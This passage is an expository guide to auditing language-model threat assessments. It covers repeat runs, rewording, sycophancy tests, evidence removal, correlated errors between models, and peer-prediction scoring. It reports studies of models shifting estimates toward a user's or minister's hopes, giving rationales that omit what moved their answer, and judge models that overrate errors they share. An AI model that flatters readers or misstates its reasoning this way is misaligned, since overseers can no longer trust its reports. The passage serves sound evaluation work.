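Repeatability and response to evidence are each easy to achieve alone. A model that gives every port a 10% chance of an attack is perfectly repeatable, but its estimate would stay at 10% even after the police had arrested the attackers. A model that reacts to everything it reads would lower its estimate after the arrests, but it might also lower it after reading an irrelevant weather report. The auditor therefore has to test the same assessment for both properties.

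### Eight changes to a port assessment

Suppose a language model has estimated the chance that one of the group's boats will explode at a berth in the port in 2027. Its sources were a seller's record of four boats, an informant's report that the group has been timing the harbour patrol, and a police summary. Its written rationale gives the informant's report as the main reason. The auditor asks for the estimate ten times in separate sessions, makes one change, and asks ten more times. The figures are invented averages.

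| Change | Before | After | What would discredit the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: ask again | 15% | 16% | Answers too scattered to act on |
| Reword the question, keeping its meaning | 15% | 14% | A clear shift either way |
| Reverse the order of the documents | 15% | 21% | A clear shift either way |
| Add that the minister hopes to show the port is safe | 15% | 9% | A shift towards the hope |
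| Add that the minister hopes for a bigger patrol budget | 15% | 22% | A shift towards the hope |
| Add a report on grain exports | 15% | 16% | A clear shift either way |
| Remove the informant's report | 15% | 14% | No clear fall |
| Reverse a finding: the seller cancelled the sale | 15% | 6% | No fall, or a rise |

The auditor needs the repeat runs to decide what counts as a clear shift. If individual answers have a standard deviation of three percentage points, the difference between two averages of ten has a standard error of 3 × √(2/10), or about 1.3 points. With eight comparisons, a cautious auditor would ignore differences of less than about four points.

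In three of the tests where this assessment's estimate should have stayed the same, it changed. The order of the documents affects the estimate, although each document is dated and the contents are the same. The minister's hopes affect it even more. The estimate more than doubles from one hope to the other, so nobody should treat the 15% as an independent judgement.

Cancelling the boat sale moves the estimate in the right direction. Removing the informant's report hardly moves it, which contradicts the rationale unless another document contains the same information. The police summary may draw on the same informant, so the auditor should also try removing both documents.

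### Repeat runs and rewording

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Setting it to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites earlier studies in which answers varied even at settings that should have made them deterministic.

Repeated forecasts often vary only modestly. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a system that ran five times on each of 50 prediction-market questions, using GPT-5.4 and a smaller version of it. The standard deviation was below ten percentage points on 94% to 96% of the questions. This is reassuring for a question with even odds, but much less so for an unlikely threat, where a standard deviation just under ten points could move a 15% estimate to about 5% or 25%.

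*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) reports on 18,225 economic forecasts, three for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variance came from differences between survey responses and 4% from differences between repeated forecasts for the same response. These shares depend on how varied the cases are. Among ports whose real risks all lie between 1% and 3%, the same amount of variation between repeats could hide every difference that matters.

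A model's stated confidence may not show how much its answers vary either. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) asked a small forecasting model 296 questions ten times each at a range of temperatures. As the temperature rose, the share of answers that matched the most common one fell from 66% to 30%, but the model's average confidence stayed near 50%. About 37% of its answers were right.

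Repeating the same prompt also doesn't show whether a change in wording would change the answer. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose genes from experimental data and returned identical lists each time they received the same prompt. But in one case a small change in wording reduced the overlap between lists to 0.15, on a scale where 1 means that the longer list contains all of the shorter one. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared answers to six wordings of each multiple-choice question, and in 15% to 30% of cases a model gave at least two different answers.

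Averaging many runs reduces the random scatter, but it can't remove a bias that comes from one wording.

### Probability words that don't change

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested whether the words that models use for risk are repeatable and respond to evidence. They simulated the output of a prediction system as 100 lists of 100 probabilities each. Each list combined one of ten central figures, between 5% and 95%, with one of ten degrees of spread around it.

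Nine models read each list in six invented settings: floods, cancer, allergic reactions to a drug, gambling, restaurants and hikes to see the aurora. For each list, each model had to pick one of seven likelihood terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven certainty terms, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The researchers repeated every prompt ten times at each of ten temperatures, for a total of 60,000 requests per model.

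The researchers' consistency score is the share of answer pairs that match among the ten repeats. If nine of the ten answers agree, 36 of the 45 pairs match and the score is 0.80. The researchers used ten versions of the instructions but kept the same version within each set of repeats, so the score doesn't measure sensitivity to rewording.

The calibration score measures how often a model's stronger words go with higher numbers. It compares every pair of lists to which the model gave different words, with ties counting half. A model that calls a 35% risk "likely" and a 65% risk "unlikely" gets no credit for that pair. The researchers then multiply the result by log(*k*)/log(7), where *k* is the number of different words the model used, to penalise a narrow vocabulary. For the certainty words, the number measures how tightly the list clusters.

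| Model | Likelihood: consistency | Likelihood: calibration | Certainty: consistency | Certainty: calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
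| Gemma 3 4B | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

DeepSeek R1 7B resembles the model that always outputs 10%. It nearly always repeated its likelihood word, but the word was barely related to the risk. GPT-5.4 did very well on likelihood. It also always repeated its certainty words, but they stayed within a narrow, moderate range no matter how tightly the values clustered.

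Higher temperatures made most models less consistent and slightly better calibrated, probably because they used a wider range of words. The setting also affected scores, but in no consistent direction, and high stakes made no systematic difference. Giving the models the list's central figure and tightness directly didn't improve their scores, so their difficulty seems to be choosing words rather than summarising the list.

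The study's "calibration" score compares a model's use of likelihood words only with its own use of them elsewhere. It is not based on a track record, since no flood or cancer occurred in the study. A model could call a 45% risk "very unlikely" and a 55% risk "unlikely" and still get a perfect score, provided that it used all seven words in rising order. In a side check, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues compared the likelihood words with published ranges, including those of the UN's climate panel. GPT-5.4 was off by eight percentage points on average, and the other models in that check by 24 to 41. GPT-5.4 therefore uses the words roughly as experts do, but the check did not test whether its forecasts come true.

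The low certainty scores are also weaker evidence against the models than they seem. The formula would give 0.36 to a model that used only two of the seven words in perfect order, but about 0.50 to one that picked among all seven at random. Even the most widely spread lists had a standard deviation of only about seven points, so a model that never called them "completely uncertain" may have been right. When the researchers measured certainty by the variance of the values, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57.

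### The reader's opinion

A sycophantic model shifts its answer towards the user's views. Sycophancy is hard to detect because an opinion can be evidence. If the head of the harbour patrol thinks an attack is likely, a sensible assessor might raise the estimate.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked for each probability three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third party believing that the outcome will occur, and with the user believing it. The opinion is the same in the second and third prompts, so any extra shift in the third comes from who holds it. The questions were about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether they were acceptable in a given culture.

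The researchers measured shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Adding the user's opinion shifted estimates by an average of 0.15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.16 for the smallest Llama 3.2 model. If the logarithm is natural, shifts of that size would turn a 15% estimate into about 17%, 21% and 36%.

Most of GPT-4o-mini's shift (0.32) appeared even when a third party held the opinion, while nearly all of the Llama model's shift appeared only when the user held it. For every model in the comparison, the user's opinion had a statistically significant extra effect. These models are small or superseded, so the size of the effects may not apply to current models, but the same test can be run on them without known outcomes.

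For a threat assessment, hinting at what the reader hopes is a cleaner test than stating an opinion, because a minister's hope is not evidence about the attackers. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) uses the term "goal-conditioned analytical sycophancy" for cases where such cues change a data analysis. The auditor should hint in both directions, as *SWAY* (2026) does by nudging a model towards a stance and then away from it. If the model had already rated the threat as low as it could, a hint that the port is safe could not lower the rating further, so that hint alone would reveal nothing.

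### How far an estimate should move

It is usually clear in which direction new evidence should move an estimate. The right distance also depends on how much evidence the assessor already had. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gives the standard formula for a rate. If an assessor's initial view counts for *w* observations and puts the rate at *a*, and it then sees a rate of *b* in *n* trials and *c* in *m* new ones, its estimate should be

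(*wa* + *nb* + *mc*) / (*w* + *n* + *m*)

Suppose two assessors both estimate that 30% of boats get past the patrol. Each began with a view worth two trials, then one saw ten drills and the other saw a hundred, and 30% of boats got through in both sets. If eight boats get through in ten new drills, the first assessor should move to 53% and the second to 34%. An auditor who saw only the two original estimates could not tell which assessor had moved too far.

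Most threat evidence doesn't come as counts, but an auditor can still ask the model for the probabilities used in Bayes' rule. If the model gives a 15% chance of an attack, and a 60% chance that police would find patrol timetables in a member's flat if an attack is coming and 20% if not, then finding them should raise its estimate to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.17), or 35%. Atwell and colleagues made this calculation for the models they tested and compared the results with the models' direct estimates. With no opinion in the prompt, the typical gap ranged from 20 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini to 45 for Mistral 7B. Like the averaging rule for expected evidence, this tests a model against its own numbers, which may all be wrong.

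Current models do at least tend to adjust their estimates in the right direction when given new evidence. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) tested fifteen set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on everyday situations, each paired with one sentence that made a conclusion more likely and one that made it less likely. Estimates moved in the right direction by 16 to 29 points on average. Introducing the sentence with "Someone said that" reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in thirteen of the set-ups. Some reduction is reasonable for hearsay, but in at least seven set-ups the phrase also made estimates move in the wrong direction more often, which hearsay does not justify. Jhang does not claim that the estimates moved by the right amount, because the people who labelled the sentences gave only directions.

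Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, used human forecasters as the standard for how much a forecast should change. They matched Metaculus questions with news articles to make 1,613 pairs, then compared each model's revision with the change in the crowd's forecast. They concluded that the models revised their forecasts far too little. The best model agreed with the crowd on whether the forecast should rise, fall or stay the same only 35% of the time, compared with a third for guessing.

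That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They answered on a ten-step scale, but any change in the crowd's forecast counted as a move. If the crowd went from 31% to 32%, a model could agree only by moving a whole step, about ten points. Jhang also points out that the study never directly compares how far the models and the humans moved. When Yuan, Ding and Vlachos asked only for the direction, agreement rose to 49% for the best model. It fell to 44% when that model read all the earlier news along with the latest item, and the larger models more often predicted a rise when the crowd had not moved.

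Other work suggests that models can also revise too much. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) mentions preliminary tests in which models made larger revisions after reading opposing news, whereas expert forecasters typically revise often and in small steps. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that recent news sometimes made forecasts worse, partly because models gave too much weight to rumours. So a reader cannot safely apply a general correction, such as doubling every revision.

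Reversing a finding largely avoids the question of how much a model's answer should change, because such a large change in the evidence should produce an obvious change in the answer. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a security company that first blames an intrusion on a deceptive email and later corrects this to a remote-desktop connection. A model that still blames the email after seeing the correction has failed, whatever probability it gives.

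### Removing evidence instead of reading the rationale

A rationale is more text from the same model, and nothing guarantees that it lists whatever moved the estimate. Sarfati and colleagues made a larger forecasting model answer without writing any reasoning first. On 67% of questions, it gave the same answer it usually gave after reasoning, with nearly the same confidence. For those questions, the reasoning can hardly have produced the answer.

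Removing a document tests its influence directly, because everything else in the prompt stays the same. Sarfati and colleagues did this with the small forecasting model, removing one news article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions. Of 1,303 removals, 460 changed the stated probability by more than five points. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it did between ordinary repeats, so a reader comparing the two rationales would have had no sign that the article mattered.

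The 23% may be too high. Each probability was an average of only three answers, so some of the 460 shifts could be due to chance, and a chance shift would naturally leave the reasoning unchanged. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes a stricter procedure that runs every version ten times and keeps only prompts where the original answer appears in at least 70% of runs.

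The model disclosed its use of evidence much more often when the researchers had planted that evidence. They added one misleading article to each of 489 questions. The model adopted and cited the false evidence on 81% of the questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. Here the rationale disclosed the evidence behind the forecast, but the forecast was still bad because the model treated almost any plausible article as strong evidence.

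Removing a document does not always show whether an assessment depended on it. If two documents contain the same decisive fact, removing only one of them may change nothing. The gap left by a missing document can also affect the answer. *MM-SCALE* (2026) tested models that judged moral situations from pictures and text, and replaced the picture with a grey patch. The rating often stayed the same even when the rationale had seemed to rely on the picture. But because a grey patch is itself an unusual input, *MM-SCALE* treats a changed rating only as a sign of sensitivity, not as proof of how the model reached its verdict.

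## Agreement between assessors and the independence of their errors

Rewording a question or removing a document tests only one assessor. Readers can also ask a second and a third assessor and compare the answers. Agreement seems reassuring because people or models that work separately should rarely make the same mistake.

Suppose three assessors judge which states have a hidden stock of nerve agent, and each misjudges 20% of the states that have one and 20% of those that don't. If their errors are independent, all three are right about 0.8³ of the states, or 51.2%, and all three are wrong about 0.2³, or 0.8%. So when all three agree, they are right 98.5% of the time.

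Now suppose that for 60% of the states all three repeat the same informant, who is also wrong 20% of the time. All three are then right about 68.5% of the states, and all three are wrong about 12.3%. When they agree, they are right 85% of the time, which is little better than the 80% for one assessor alone.

Shared errors matter even more for rare dangers. If only one state in a hundred has a stock, a single assessor who says a particular state has one is right about 4% of the time. When all three assessors say so, they are right 39% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 5% if they share the informant.

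### How many assessors a panel is worth

A simple formula measures the loss. Suppose *n* assessors estimate a quantity, their errors all have the same variance *V*, and every pair of errors has correlation *r*. If the errors were independent, the average of the estimates would have an error variance of *V*/*n*. With correlation, the variance is *V* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. An independent panel would have the same variance if its size were

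*effective number* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten language models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 therefore count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6 independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | 3 assessors | 10 assessors | 100 assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.6 no number of models would count as two.

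Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) caution in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. It also does not reflect any constant error the assessors make across all questions, because correlation only measures how errors vary from question to question. If ten assessors all overstate every risk by ten percentage points, their average will be ten points too high even if their errors are otherwise uncorrelated.

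### Iraq's mobile laboratories

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the official inquiry into their mistake, found that this judgement rested largely on the belief that Iraq had mobile laboratories. That belief came almost entirely from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service debriefed him and passed on his claims, but would not let the Americans question him directly. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the US Defense Intelligence Agency distributed almost 100 reports from him. They all depended on his honesty, so they amounted to a single piece of evidence about whether the laboratories existed.

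Three other sources, with one report each, seemed to corroborate Curveball. US officials issued a notice in May 2002 that one of them was a fabricator, but nobody withdrew his report, and analysts were using it again by July. Another took back his account in 2003. The inquiry found the third source unreliable too, but the details are classified. In May 2004, after investigators in Iraq had found no sign of a mobile programme, the CIA withdrew Curveball's reports as fabricated.

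*Case Study* also helps to explain why several bad sources agreed. Analysts began with a reasonable hypothesis that Iraq was still hiding weapons, and gradually came to presume it was true. They then accepted flawed reports that fitted it and discounted evidence that didn't. If analysts filter reports this way, the remaining reports will agree even if their sources have had no contact with each other.

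Different evidence did not guarantee independent judgements either. Most agencies inferred from Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Department of Energy reached the same conclusion partly from reports of a uranium deal with Niger, which turned out to rest on forged documents. One witness told the inquiry that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq wasn't rebuilding, which suggests that its agreement was not independent confirmation, though it could have looked like it.

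### Seven teams at one ammonia plant

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes an EU-funded exercise in which seven teams from companies, research institutes and a safety regulator analysed the risks of the same ammonia store. The teams received the same documents, could visit the site, and agreed on some common assumptions.

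The teams' estimates still differed by up to four orders of magnitude. For a rupture or disconnection of the arm that unloads trucks, they ranged from about once in 270 years to about once in 6.7 million years. If one of the pressurised tanks burst, one team estimated that people might die up to 570 metres away, while another estimated 3,800 metres. These two distances would have led a planner to very different decisions about where to allow houses.

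Some of the disagreement was about what to count. For one feeding pipe, the length that teams included ranged from 10 to 1,000 metres. Only some teams allowed for the hours when equipment stood idle. The teams considered different causes of failure, used different databases, and sometimes took different numbers from the same database. Differing definitions of the accident were a major source of disagreement about its consequences, just as threat assessors might disagree about what counts as an attack on a port.

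The highest and lowest estimates for the truck arm differ by a factor of about 25,000, so at least one of them is wrong by a factor of more than 150, whatever the true rate is. We can conclude this even though nobody can observe a loading arm for millions of years to measure that rate. One team working alone would probably not have revealed this much uncertainty. In an earlier exercise that Lauridsen and colleagues mention, individual teams' error ranges were much narrower than the spread between the teams.

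The six teams that used probabilities largely agreed on which accidents were the most and least likely, although their estimates differed. All six put the catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely. The seventh team, which counted how many independent failures an accident required, put it among the most likely. Lauridsen and colleagues point out that counting failures ignores how probable each one is. This is a good reason to prefer the other six teams' rankings. That they were the majority is a weaker reason, because they shared a general approach and could have shared its faults.

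### Shared errors in language models

Two language models can make the same mistake without either copying the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often pairs of models chose the same wrong option on exam questions that both got wrong. On questions with three wrong options, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On a second set, where most questions had nine wrong options, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

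More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for similarities such as a shared developer. On the first set, a shared developer added about two percentage points to the agreement rate, while each standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model added more than five points. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure of similarity.

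Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options tempt almost everyone and some questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that estimates of excess correlation shrank considerably, or even reversed, once the analysis allowed for the difficulty of each question. This is a fair objection to the claim that models are unusually alike. But it doesn't make their agreement better evidence that they are right, because readers of a threat assessment usually can't tell whether they have asked one of the hard questions that every model gets wrong.

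Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, set a stricter standard in a study of 38 models. They used the other models' responses to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were, and the average pair still shared more errors than these estimates predicted. To look for signs that two models would fail independently, they also compressed pairs of the models' responses to open-ended prompts together and measured how many patterns the texts shared. The pairs with the fewest shared patterns had about half as much excess agreement on errors as the pairs with the most. How much the responses differed in meaning had almost no effect on this excess.

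Hossain and colleagues tested newer models by having them choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges. Five smaller open models, each used with two styles of prompt, gave ten judges whose errors had a correlation of only 0.21, so they counted as about 3.5 independent judges. Some of the leading models' shared errors may be mistakes in the reference answers, which would make all three look wrong at once. This problem grows as models improve, because they make fewer real errors and mistaken reference answers account for a larger share of the apparent ones.

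Choosing a model from another developer helps less than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which tested models that answer questions about images, found a lower correlation between model families (0.53) than within them (0.67), but its 17 models were still equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

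*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) is closer to threat assessment because its fifteen models had to estimate unfamiliar quantities. When one model answered repeatedly, its answers scattered almost independently around its own average. But the average errors of different models were correlated at about 0.65 after corrections for extreme cases, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families. Averaging 30 answers from one of these models would therefore remove most of the scatter, but averaging across all fifteen would still leave much of the error they share.

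The correlation between forecasting errors is hard to measure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved questions, and concludes that they work like a single oracle with some noise. But Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, coded 0 or 1, so the models' errors on each question all include the same outcome. Suppose two machines pick probabilities at random between 0 and 1 for events that happen half the time. Their forecasts are unrelated, but their errors have a correlation of 0.75. The 0.77 is therefore very weak evidence that the models think alike. Spiro's finding that all three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, is better evidence of a shared fault.

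### One model grading another

An agency might ask one model to check an assessment that another model wrote. Kim and colleagues tested a simple version of this by marking models' exam answers against a judge model's answers instead of the answer key. When both models chose the same wrong option, this method counted the mistake as correct. Every judge therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answers were wrong.

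A reviewing model's approval is least reliable on mistakes that both models tend to make, which is where readers most need it. Its objections are more useful because a person can investigate them, though the reviewer may be wrong.

### Whether averaging improves forecasts

Averaging is a common way to combine assessors who disagree. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, set out the identity that determines how much it helps:

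*squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average*

Suppose three models give a 10%, a 20% and a 60% chance of an attack on a port, for an average of 30%. If there is no attack, their squared errors average 0.137, and the squared error of the 30% forecast is 0.090. If there is an attack, the figures are 0.537 and 0.490. Averaging the forecasts lowers the squared error by 0.047 in both cases, entirely because the models disagree, so averaging three identical forecasts would not lower it. The average forecast can still be worse than the best individual forecast, as it is here in both cases.

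Averaging several runs of one system usually helps, as it did in Yuan and colleagues' experiment on reconciling forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) also found that a simple average clearly beat a single forecast and that more elaborate variants added little.

Averaging different models has produced weaker results. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the average of four models scored 0.219, compared with 0.217 for the best of them and 0.176 for the prediction market's price. Seven models in *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) gave such similar football forecasts that their average improved on the typical model's Brier score by only 0.0047.

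An average that matches the best model is still useful. The researchers knew which of the four models was best because they had the outcomes. Someone estimating an unobservable threat often has no such record, and using the average avoids the risk of choosing the worst model.

Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic looked for the best team of five forecasts on 113 questions. It contained two from a model they had trained to forecast and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where a 50% forecast earns 0 and a perfect one earns 100. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts differed more from the others. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other. The researchers chose the best of 101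 possible teams on the same questions they used to score it, and they give no margins of error, so the team's advantage might be smaller on new questions.

### Choosing a second opinion

*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) lists conditions under which assessors' errors are nearly independent, such as when the assessors did not communicate, work on different principles, or have independent sources of information. For the port assessment, different sources are probably the most valuable. If the informant lied about the group timing the patrol, his report may mislead every model that reads it, whoever developed the model. A second assessor could work from satellite images or the seller's accounts instead, although an assessor who sees only half the evidence may be less accurate.

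A different kind of model can also help. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On a second data set, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Independence is useful only when the assessor also does better than chance, because random guesses are independent too.

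Human reviewers should write down their own estimates before they read the model's draft. Spiro notes that earlier research found that seeing other people's predictions can make a group's opinions less diverse and its average less accurate. The same precaution applies to a panel of cyber experts whose estimates will be compared with a model's. Spiro found no clear sign that language models had influenced forecasters on Metaculus after ChatGPT's release, but the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured.

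### Error rates from disagreement

Disagreement can prove that at least one assessor is wrong. Suppose two models sort 1,000 cargo manifests into suspicious and harmless and disagree on 300. Exactly one model is wrong about each of those 300, so at least one model made 150 or more errors. If they had agreed on every manifest, they might both have been right every time or have made the same 400 mistakes.

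Different probabilities do not always conflict. One analyst may give an attack a 10% chance and another 40% because the second has read an additional report, and both may be well calibrated. But if two assessments use the same stated assumptions, and one gives the boat a one in three chance of getting past the patrol while the other gives it three in four, they can't both be right.

A majority vote may not settle such a conflict correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of fifteen models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. The majority was right on only 84.3%, while the best model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. An expert reviewing the minority answers would have found many correct ones that the vote discarded.

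With a third model, the pattern of agreement can even reveal how accurate each one is, under strong assumptions. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, developed a general method based on how the models' answers vary together. A simpler version assumes that each model is equally likely to be wrong about suspicious and harmless manifests, that its accuracy is above 50%, and that the errors are independent. Write *a* for twice a model's accuracy minus one, and *m* for twice the share of manifests on which two models agree minus one. Then *m* for any pair is the product of their two values of *a*, and the three pairs give

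*a*₁ = √(*m*₁₂ × *m*₁₃ / *m*₂₃)

Suppose models A and B agree on 74% of the manifests, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The formula gives A an accuracy of 90%, B 80% and C 70%. Now suppose those are the true accuracies, but B and C share many errors and so agree on 80% of the manifests.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Inferred accuracy if errors are independent | 90% | 80% | 70% |
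| Inferred accuracy if B and C share errors | 75% | 97% | 82% |

The shared errors make the best model look like the worst, and nothing in the three agreement rates reveals the problem.

Other methods use additional information. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) adapts the Hui-Walter paradigm from epidemiology, which compares several tests across several populations but still relies on independent errors. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) adds logical constraints, such as mutually exclusive categories, and its accuracy estimates came within a few percent of the truth on four data sets. All these methods suit large numbers of similar classifications better than a single forecast of war. Shared errors are also a problem for peer prediction, which scores assessors by one another's answers.

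Hossain and colleagues recommend testing the models on a small set of examples with trusted answers, to see which mistakes they share before relying on their agreement. An agency assessing hidden stocks of nerve agent could test the models on countries that inspectors have already searched, provided that the models have not read the inspectors' reports.

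## Scoring assessors by one another's answers

For many threats, an agency has no trusted answers to test its assessors against, only the assessors' own answers. Economists have devised methods, known collectively as peer prediction, to reward honest answers in this situation.

Ordinary scoring can fail even when the truth will eventually come out. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 such schemes, gives the example of an analyst who forecasts whether a firm will go bankrupt. If the firm pays her for accuracy after the quarter ends, she can collect only if it survives, so she does best by reporting zero risk. A forecaster of a global catastrophe has the same incentive. Language models aren't paid, but developers train them to give answers that score higher, so a badly designed score can distort their answers too.

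### Rewards for agreement

The simplest scheme rewards two assessors when their answers match. This gives them a reason to guess the common view and withhold what only they know. Lehmann illustrates the problem with a game in which two players label the same picture. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

The same thing can happen with threats. Suppose one state in ten has a hidden stock of nerve agent, and each member of a large panel examines separate evidence. 80% of the assessors find their evidence alarming if the state has a stock, and 20% do if it doesn't. Everyone knows these figures. An assessor with alarming evidence should conclude that there is a 31% chance of a stock and a 38% chance that any given colleague also has alarming evidence. If the agency pays for matching answers, she is more likely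 to be paid if she reports that her evidence was reassuring. If everyone reasons this way, the agency will receive reassuring reports about every state.

In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a remedy in which the agency still asks each assessor only what she found, but converts her answer into a forecast of a colleague's report. The forecast gives a 38% chance that the colleague will report alarming evidence if she reports alarming evidence herself, and a 22% chance if she reports reassuring evidence. The agency then uses the Brier score to compare the forecast with the colleague's actual report. If her colleagues report honestly, an assessor with alarming evidence believes the 38% figure, so an honest report gives her the best expected score.

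If all the assessors agree to report reassuring evidence whatever they find, each gets a Brier score of 0.047, better than the 0.187 they would average by being honest. Lehmann describes an experiment in which online workers played a simple version of this game repeatedly. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, while those on a fixed fee were more truthful. The task required no effort beyond reporting a signal, which favoured the fixed fee.

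Some later schemes remove the reward for such coordination by asking many questions. One kind scores two assessors by the rate at which they match on the same question minus the rate at which they match on different questions. Always reporting reassuring evidence then earns nothing. Honest assessors in the example match 68% of the time on the same question and 61.5% on different ones, so they earn 0.065. But if the assessors all repeat one informant, they make the same errors, always match on the same question, and earn 0.385, about six times as much.

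### Prelec's Bayesian truth serum

To convert reports into forecasts, the agency has to know how common stocks are and how often the evidence misleads. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, avoids this by asking each assessor for two things: an answer, and a prediction of what share of the panel will choose each answer. The score is

*score* = ln(*x*/*g*) + *a* × the sum over all answers of *x*ₖ × ln(*y*ₖ/*x*ₖ)

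Here *x* is the share of the panel that chose the same answer as this assessor, and *g* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. In the second part, *x*ₖ is the share that chose answer *k*, *y*ₖ is this assessor's prediction of it, and *a* is a positive weight that the agency sets. The first part, called the information score, is positive for an answer that is more common than the panel predicted. The second part is at most zero and reaches zero when the assessor predicts every share exactly.

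Suppose everyone on a panel predicts that 15% of the panel will call an attack "imminent", and 30% do. Those 30% get an information score of ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69. The other 70% get ln(0.70/0.85), or −0.19, because everyone expected 85% to give their answer. With *a* set to 1, everyone also loses 0.07 for the inaccurate prediction. The minority outscores the majority, but this doesn't prove that an attack is imminent.

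Assessors can expect better scores for honest answers because they treat their own evidence as a clue to what others have seen. In the nerve agent example, assessors with alarming evidence expect 38% of the panel to have alarming evidence, while those with reassuring evidence expect only 22%. An assessor with alarming evidence therefore expects the panel to underpredict alarming reports. The table shows the scores she can expect under each scheme if everyone else is honest.

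| Scheme | If she reports alarming evidence | If she reports reassuring evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement: chance of a match | 38% | 62% |
| Peer prediction (2005): expected Brier score, lower is better | 0.237 | 0.265 |
| Truth serum: expected information score, higher is better | 0.13 | −0.31 |

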